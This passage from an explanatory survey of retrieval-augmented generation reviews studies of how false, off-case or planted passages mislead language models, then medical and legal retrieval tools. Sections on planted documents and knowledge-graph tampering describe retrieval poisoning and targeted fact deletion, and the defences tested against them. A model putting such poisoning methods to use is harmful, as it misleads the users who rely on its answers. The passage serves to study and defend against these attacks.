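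These figures also show what share of false articles a system can tolerate before retrieval makes it less accurate than it is unaided. If a share *p* of questions is paired with factually corrupted articles and the rest with clean ones, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy is 99.9 − 49.5*p*, which drops below its unaided 77.1 once *p* exceeds 46%. The limit is 24% for Qwen3-32B, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4, 79% for Llama 3.1 8B and 84% for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama's limit is high because it answers few questions correctly unaided, and Opus's because it often rejects false articles. Ordinary documents would give much lower limits because they seldom contain the answer outright. If true passages raised DeepSeek-R1 only to 82%, its limit would be about 16%.

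Clutter and typos did far less harm than false statements, but the design makes this almost inevitable, because articles with clutter or typos still contain the letter of the correct option. A model that relied on a misprinted figure would still choose the right option. The clutter is also only two or three extra sentences, a much milder test than NoisyBench's long distractors.

In the mixed condition, about 79% of the articles that the search returned were corrupted versions. But half of the corrupted versions only add clutter or typos, so most of the retrieved articles probably still supported the right answer. That would explain why all five models did far better in this condition than with false articles alone.

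The severity of factual corruption made little difference to the harm it did, but contradictions did the most harm at the middle level for four of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% at that level, compared with 55.7% for hedged contradictions and 56.1% for blunt ones. No human readers checked the severity levels, so this pattern may reflect how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the passages.

Accuracy without retrieval did not predict resistance to false passages. Without retrieval, Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6, but it scored 45 points lower when given factually corrupted articles. Opus is the newest of the five models, and the two used different retrieval software, so the gap may not come entirely from the models.

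### When to defer to a passage

Retrieval can correct a model only if the model sometimes accepts a passage over its own answer. A model that always accepts the passage will repeat any errors in the passages it retrieves. It therefore has to estimate, for each question, whether the passage or its own answer is more likely to be right.

By default, recent models accept nearly any false statement placed before a question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the questions were obscure, and the models had answered only about half to three-fifths of them correctly on their own. But knowing the answer hardly helped Claude. In a version that reminded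 it of its earlier answer, it switched to the false one on 93% of the questions it had got right and 95% of those it had got wrong.

The test may overstate how readily the models accept false statements, because a statement followed by a question can look like a request to answer from the statement. The results depended heavily on the instructions. On 100 of the questions, three models used the false sentence every time when told to rely only on the document, but only 6% to 12% of the time when told that the document might contain errors and to use their own knowledge. Under the second instruction, two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still used it 51% and 71% of the time.

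Not every system should tell its model to trust its own knowledge over retrieved passages. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured the harm from trusting either source too much, using 3,629 questions about news events. Each question came with a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer. About half of the events happened before the models' training data ended and half afterwards.

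When told that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer it believed, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers about earlier events and 92.0% of those about later events. It had no knowledge of the later events to check the passage against.

Lai and Huang then tried a seemingly safer prompt, which told the model to answer from the passage if it was sufficient and trustworthy, and otherwise to decline. On the earlier events, GPT-5.1 adopted more false answers with this prompt (74.8%), and its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. In a comparison on 902 later events, all five models gave the most false answers when told to put the passage first without any check, and adding the check reduced them. The harm therefore seems to come from the instruction to put the passage first, and a plausible false passage can pass the check.

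Another prompt warned the model that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told it to prioritize its own knowledge. This restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers that the checking prompt had lost on earlier events, and accuracy on true passages barely fell. On the 902 later events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, compared with 82.3% under the original prompt.

The same trade-off appears with facts from knowledge graphs. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that, across six models, accuracy with the wrong context was 0.5% under a strict instruction to use the context and 23.1% under a permissive one. With the right context, accuracy was 57.9% under the strict instruction and 62.7% under the permissive one, so the strict instruction brought no visible benefit.

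### Mixtures of true and false passages

Searches usually return several passages, of which only some are false. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave models 100 questions about common misconceptions, with three passages for each. The table shows each model's damage rate, which is how often it abandoned an answer it had got right without the passages.

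| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Most of the damage occurred even without false passages. Of the 74 questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, it got 42 wrong when given three false passages and 28 wrong when given three clean ones. A keyword search chose the clean passages and nobody checked them, so some may not have contained the answer.

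The confidence ratings help explain this. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most about 0.4, so most were hedged. Clean passages seem mainly to have made the model unsure, while false ones made it state wrong answers firmly. Llama's ratings rose by almost the same amount. The sample is small, one person assigned the ratings, and both models date from 2024.

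### True passages about a different case

A passage can mislead without being false. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 959 multiple-choice questions built around this problem. For example, one question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. One passage correctly gives the figure for 1 January 2016, and another falsely gives that figure for 2015, so both point to the same wrong option.

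A model's answer from the first passage depends on the assumption that the wage did not change during the year. Nothing in the passage supports this assumption, and here it is false.

The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, none of which wrote out its reasoning, so current models may do considerably better. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage.

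| Passages in the prompt | Chose the wrong option that the passage supports |
|---|---|
| True, but about a different case | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| Different case, with the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, after the correct passage | 3.9% |
| False, before the correct passage | 38.1% |

Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the errors caused by true passages, because the two figures are compatible and the model can identify which one applies. A false passage contradicts the correct one, and the models tended to follow whichever came first. A search may rank the false passage first.

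Some of the answers that the models seemed to know were lucky guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, only 62% of the right answers stayed right when the researchers reordered the options. For the answers that stayed right, the models chose the wrong option about 18% of the time when given a true passage about a different case and 58% when given a false one. Without this filter, the rates on the same subset were 28% and 71%.

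When asked directly whether a passage about a different case applied to the question, the models correctly answered "not applicable" only 62.4% of the time. Even when they had recognised the mismatch, they chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and to decline otherwise, halved the errors from these passages. But the models then declined 78% of the questions, all of which they could have answered unaided. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the only passage was the correct one.

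### Planted documents and defences

People can also plant false documents, for example on a website that anyone can edit. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *ShieldRAG* with 100 questions from each of three public tests. Models read five retrieved passages per question, and the researchers added up to five false documents, all supporting the same wrong answer. In one of the worst cases, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions that people had typed into Google was 90% without retrieval and 5% with it.

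The researchers also compared several defences:

- **RobustRAG** answers from each passage separately and combines the answers, so that one false passage can't influence how the model reads the others.
- **Astute RAG** has the model write down what it already knows, group this with the passages that agree with it, and choose between conflicting groups.
- **TrustRAG** removes groups of suspiciously similar passages and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge.
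- **ShieldRAG** answers from each passage separately, then runs a new search for each candidate answer that leaves out the passages already used. The model gives its final answer from a summary of the new evidence and a separate note of what it knows.

The table shows averages over the three tests for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 73.0% without retrieval. The last column shows how often the model gave the planted answer.

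| Defence | Accuracy, no planted documents | Accuracy, one planted | Accuracy, five planted | Planted answer given, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 61.3% | 25.3% | 72.7% |
| RobustRAG | 58.3% | 48.3% | 25.3% | 66.0% |
| Astute RAG | 77.0% | 71.7% | 57.7% | 29.0% |
| TrustRAG | 73.0% | 71.7% | 62.7% | 16.0% |
| ShieldRAG | 80.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 9.7% |
| ShieldRAG without the note of what the model knows | 77.0% | 75.0% | 63.7% | 17.0% |

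With one planted document per question, undefended retrieval scored 12 points below no retrieval, and ShieldRAG was the only defence that clearly outperformed no retrieval. With five planted documents, no defence did better than no retrieval, though ShieldRAG came close. An attacker who knew how ShieldRAG's first filter worked raised the share of planted answers from 20% to 27% on one of the tests.

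Cross-checking passages does little against planted documents, because the attacker writes them to agree and five of them can fill all five places in the search results. RobustRAG's combined answers then support the attacker's claim. RobustRAG also scored lower than undefended retrieval when no documents were planted.

About eight points of ShieldRAG's accuracy with five planted documents come from having the model recall its own answer separately. This works well on public questions that Llama can mostly answer anyway. Lai and Huang tried a similar method on events after o4-mini's training. They asked the model to answer first, compare its answer with the passage, and keep its own if the two conflicted. It adopted 84.1% of the false answers, slightly more than the 82.3% under the original prompt. It had hardly any correct answers of its own to keep. The same would apply to a company's internal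 prices or any other fact found only in the collection. Answering first also had a limited effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. When the model's own answer appeared earlier in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 85% of the time instead of 99%, while Gemini barely changed.

Another defence gives more weight to reliable sources. In the standard weighted vote, with two possible answers and independent sources, a source that is right with probability *p* gets the weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one source of the first kind outvotes five of the second. The hard part is estimating *p*. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates it by checking sources against each other on a set of factual questions, then takes a weighted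 vote. Many sources that copy the same error could still look reliable because they agree with each other.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead sets a reliability score by hand for each type of source. Its test had only 120 documents and ten questions, and the method did worse than ordinary ranking on two of the questions. The false documents were also labeled as coming from low-rated types of source, so the method was bound to push some of them down, but it would have moved up a false statement on a trusted site.

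### Tampering with a knowledge graph

Public knowledge graphs are open to the same kind of interference, and editors have made coordinated false changes to Wikidata in the past, according to *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The paper's experiment removed facts instead of adding false ones. It tested a system that answers questions by turning them into database queries over Wikidata or DBpedia, another public graph. Deleting a few facts connected with a chosen answer could make the system get that answer wrong, while its answers to other questions mostly stayed the same, so someone checking its average accuracy would be unlikely to notice.

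A solver is more vulnerable to a false triple than a language model is, because it has no knowledge of its own to check the triple against. LLM-TH's lists of corrections wouldn't help, since they cover only the links between phrases. *Less is More* (2025) proposes screening the graph beforehand. A language model gives each triple a reliability score, and the system drops those below a threshold. The score can expose a triple that contradicts a widely known fact, such as one that places Paris in Peru. But the model may have no information about the birthplace of an obscure council member, so it could easily discard a true triple or keep a false one.

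## Retrieval for medical questions

A patient asks whether poison ivy is contagious. The answer depends on a fact doctors take for granted, that the rash is an allergic reaction to urushiol, an oil in the plant. Allergic reactions don't spread from person to person, so the rash isn't contagious. But oil left on clothes or a dog's fur can give someone else the rash.

The search has to find the fact about the oil, but a passage about urushiol and allergic dermatitis may contain none of the question's key words, "poison", "ivy" and "contagious". In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) ran a search for this question and retrieved passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character. Llama 3.1 8B then used some of that material in its answer.

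In medicine, experts can check the retrieved passages as well as the final answer, so they can tell whether a system failed to find the evidence, picked the wrong passages, or misused the right ones.

### Who judged what

Kim and colleagues used 200 questions. Half imitated the US medical licensing exams, and half came from *K-QA* (2024), a collection of questions that people had asked an online clinic. One person wanted medicine for a "cold sore and ulcer that is killing me", and a clinician would take for granted that "killing me" describes pain.

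The evaluation used 1,924 must-have statements, nearly ten per question, which are the facts that an adequate answer has to contain. Physicians had already marked them for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from explanations that experts had written, so half of the list depends partly on a model's judgement. A medical student who repeated part of the extraction agreed with GPT-4o on 81% of the statements.

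The search program, MedCPT, was trained on search logs from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each question it returned 16 passages from research abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question with and without the passages, for a total of 800 answers.

Nine medical students compared each passage with each must-have statement and matched the sources that the models cited to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, judged whether the statements in each answer were factual and whether the answer covered the must-have facts. They didn't know which model had written an answer or whether the model had used passages. The two groups made 80,482 judgements. Agreement between judges (1 is perfect) was 0.93 for matching sources and about 0.75 for relevance and completeness, but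 only 0.51 for factuality.

### Finding, choosing and using a passage

Only 21.8% of the passages, about 3.5 out of 16, contained anything the answer required. For 31% of the questions, no passage did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have facts. Coverage was better for patient questions (53.6%) than for exam questions (27.8%), probably because an exam question describes symptoms and leaves the reader to name the disease.

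The models then chose among these passages. Of the passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, compared with 43% for Llama. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited 27.4%. Both did about twice as well as picking at random. On 31% of questions, the search had found nothing useful, so the models had no useful passages to choose.

About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage. The researchers looked up a sample of these and could not verify the existence of 77% of them. For GPT-4o, the figures were 11% and 13%.

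| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Must-have facts in the 16 passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Must-have facts in the passages the model cited | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers with no false statement, without passages | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no false statement, with passages | 62.0% | 38.5% |

The passages made the answers slightly worse. GPT-4o lost a net 12 wholly factual answers out of 200, so its damage rate on this measure was at least 9%. Llama lost two, a change too small to mean much. The share of fully complete answers also fell, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama.

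In one answer, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study that gave people 400 mg to measure how the body processes the drug but did not examine which dose was safe. In effect, the model added its own premise that researchers use the safest dose. Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were factual less often than those that cited a relevant one (85.3% versus 94.0% for Llama, and 95.2% versus 97.1% for GPT-4o).

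Kim and colleagues also sorted the must-have facts by what had happened to their evidence. The table shows how fully the answers covered each group.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without passages | GPT-4o, with | Llama, without passages | Llama, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

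The first two rows are partly circular, because a model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite the passage containing it. The last row avoids this problem because the search ran before the model wrote anything. When the search missed a fact, Llama often left out something it had included without retrieval, perhaps because it used the passages as a guide to what belonged in the answer.

Most errors were therefore failures to find evidence. About 59% of the required facts never reached the models, and another 10 percentage points (GPT-4o) or 19 points (Llama) were retrieved but not cited. If we weight each row by its share of the facts, missed evidence accounts for nearly all of Llama's omissions that came with retrieval and roughly two-thirds of GPT-4o's.

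### A better query and a filter

Kim and colleagues tried a remedy for each of the first two errors. To find better passages, they had the model first answer the question unaided, then used its written reasoning as the search query. To choose better among the results, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the students' judgements to discard irrelevant passages. This filter read the top 256 results, and if it kept none, the model answered without passages. Its F1 against the experts was only 0.62, but GPT-4o without such training reached just 0.44.

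They tested the combination on 2,374 questions from five medical exam sets and on 1,278 Clinical Challenges, four-option diagnostic puzzles published by the JAMA journals. In the table, "plain" is the original search and "improved" adds both remedies.

| Model | Exams, no search | Exams, plain | Exams, improved | JAMA, no search | JAMA, plain | JAMA, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
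| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

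Plain search lowered the exam scores of six of the nine models. The improved search beat plain search every time, but it beat no search only for models that scored below about 77% unaided. This matches the break-even pattern that the rescue and damage rates predict. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested but since overtaken, lost at least 6% of its right answers on the JAMA puzzles with plain search. Stronger models probably know most of what textbooks and abstracts contain, so the retrieved passages correct few of their errors and can still mislead them. Some of these public questions may have been in the models' training data, but the effects hardly changed when the researchers removed the items that a model seemed to have memorised.

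With Llama 3.1 8B, the filter alone scored 3.9 points higher than no search, the rewritten query alone scored 4.8 points higher, and the two together scored 6.6 points higher. With the 70B version, nearly all of the gain came from the rewritten query.

A rewritten query can repeat the model's first guess, even when that guess is wrong. In one case about a sick child, the model's reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood infection, so the search returned evidence about parvovirus and missed the right diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, which ticks transmit. The improved search found nothing relevant for six of the 27 JAMA cases that experts examined in detail, compared with five for plain search. The share of cited passages that were irrelevant fell from 51% to 36%, and Llama's accuracy on the JAMA puzzles rose despite the remaining irrelevant evidence.

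### From exams to patients

The researchers also used 2,019 notes from dermatology consultations at two Yale New Haven hospitals. The models read each note up to the doctor's assessment, then ranked the possible diagnoses. A language model checked whether the top-ranked diagnosis matched one on record.

With the improved search, Llama 3.1 8B's first choice matched 54.7% of the time, compared with 44.2% without search, and the 70B model rose from 58.7% to 64.0%. These gains on patient cases were larger than those on the exams. Plain search was much less consistent. For the 8B model, it added 2.1 points on exams, nothing on the JAMA puzzles and 8.2 points on the dermatology notes, so the exam result was a poor guide to its effect on patient cases.

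Privacy rules prevented GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from being tested on these records. The two Llama models tested on them had the lowest exam scores without search, so the dermatology result doesn't show whether search helps a strong model on real cases.

Dermatologists also reviewed the 8B model's suggestions for 40 of the patients without knowing which method had produced them. At least one of the first three diagnoses was appropriate for 29 patients without search, 30 with plain search and 34 with the improved search. Differences this small could be due to chance. With all three methods, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

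Exam questions also leave out the facts a doctor most needs a search to find, those in a particular patient's history, because no model learns them in training. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient can take ibuprofen, which can harm people with kidney disease. If the search misses the one note that records the disease, the model will probably answer as if the patient's kidneys were healthy, wrongly assuming that the record mentions no kidney disease.

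Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that such omissions are more dangerous than invented facts. A doctor can check a false statement by following its link, but nothing in the answer points to a note the search missed. All eight clinicians the lead author interviewed raised invented facts as a worry, but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked. The article is an opinion piece, and Roberts and colleagues know of no large study that measures the harm. They say one would be hard to run because someone would have to read whole records to find what the search missed. Still, the last row of Kim and colleagues' table on must-have facts is consistent with their concern.

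### Medical knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph could help with the gap between a patient's words and a doctor's. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) connects terms from many medical vocabularies, so a program can move from an everyday name to a clinical one and on to causes and treatments. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) describes one system that uses it:

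1. A similarity search compares the question with short texts from the biomedical graph.
2. The best matches serve as starting points, and the program follows links from them to collect related concepts.
3. The program writes the resulting subgraph as triples, such as (urushiol, causes, contact dermatitis).
4. Llama 3.1 8B receives the triples in its prompt and answers the question.

A medical graph has no entry for a comic-book character, so using one avoids that mistake. But if the similarity search starts from the wrong plant or disease, the program will collect true triples about the wrong thing, much as the rewritten query did with parvovirus.

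According to *Self-MedRAG* (2026), systems that combine text search with a graph, such as MedGraphRAG, are more factually accurate and give answers that are easier to trace. But building, indexing and maintaining the graph takes considerable work in a field where guidelines keep changing.

*Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey, expresses the graph's contribution as a weighted sum over the links in the subgraph. The ConceptNet networks combined their facts in a similar way. As with those networks, a higher exam score wouldn't by itself show that a medical system used the facts in its triples. Shuffling the subgraphs between patients would be an easy way to check.

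### Web search in clinical use

*PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, compared models with and without web search. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly with search, though both models are now old. Answers written with search sometimes left out correct material. When asked about a clinical trial, one model described the trial phases accurately without search but omitted them with it. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of omission.

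Newer studies mostly compare whole products. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search. For 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them.

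The main score is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's lead was largest on source quality, at +38.8.

There are several reasons for caution. OpenEvidence ran the survey, although outside researchers analysed it under a plan fixed in advance. Only 149 of the 12,000 invited physicians finished it. Longer answers tended to win on accuracy, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led among physicians who didn't use it and on questions from another source, but its lead was smaller in both cases, falling to +14.1 in the second.

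A study in *Nature Medicine* found the opposite ranking. Dennstädt reports in *Medicine* that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical tool. According to Feng and colleagues, the study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service, and 12 physicians from one institution scored each answer separately. In each study, the winning side included the product whose users had supplied the questions. Doctors may bring different questions to different tools, and developers tune each tool for the questions it gets.

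Neither result shows the effect of retrieval alone, because neither compares the same product with and without search. Spichak, a correspondent for the publisher JMIR, points to a larger gap, the lack of independent evidence on whether any of these tools improves patients' health.

Patients also see retrieved answers, for example in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined these summaries for 3,611 health questions. About 9.4% cited no source, and this share rose from 4.2% for the least complex questions to 10.6% for the most complex. The cited sources scored slightly lower than the ordinary search results on two quality checklists.

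A model may find the right page but not open it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, reports that models given identical search results answered from the short previews alone in 2.6% to 76.0% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. Answers based only on previews were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with under 2% when the model had opened a page. Outdated answers matter more in medicine than in most subjects because a new guideline can reverse an old one.

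### Legal research tools

Lawyers face a similar problem with cases that later courts have overturned. Anyone who relies on a case assumes that it is still good law, but the text of the case can't show whether it is. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial research tools on 202 preregistered legal questions. Some of the vendors had advertised that retrieval eliminated invented answers.

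The researchers marked a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They then compared those responses with the documents each tool had retrieved to find the likely causes. A response could have more than one cause.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
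| Incomplete or refused | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Share of hallucinations involving:* | | | |
| Failure to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. The products date from spring 2024, and Lexis+ AI's responses were already changing during the study, so these rates are a poor guide to the tools lawyers use now.

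The causes correspond roughly to failures in finding, choosing and using sources. Lexis+ AI failed mostly at finding them. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. It also made errors in choosing sources, such as presenting a California case as good law while citing the decision that had overturned it.

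Westlaw's errors came mostly from misusing the passages it had retrieved. For example, it wrongly credited a court with recognising players' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the passage described an announcement by the defendant. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

The percentages for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI are each based on only about 34 hallucinated responses, and the researchers couldn't see which excerpts each model had received. When a response cited a source that doesn't apply, the search may have failed to find a better one, or the model may have chosen the wrong one. In some cases the cause is clear. For example, Ask Practical Law AI answered that courts still judge abortion restrictions by whether they impose an "undue burden", although all three articles it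 cited discuss the Supreme Court decision that ended that test.
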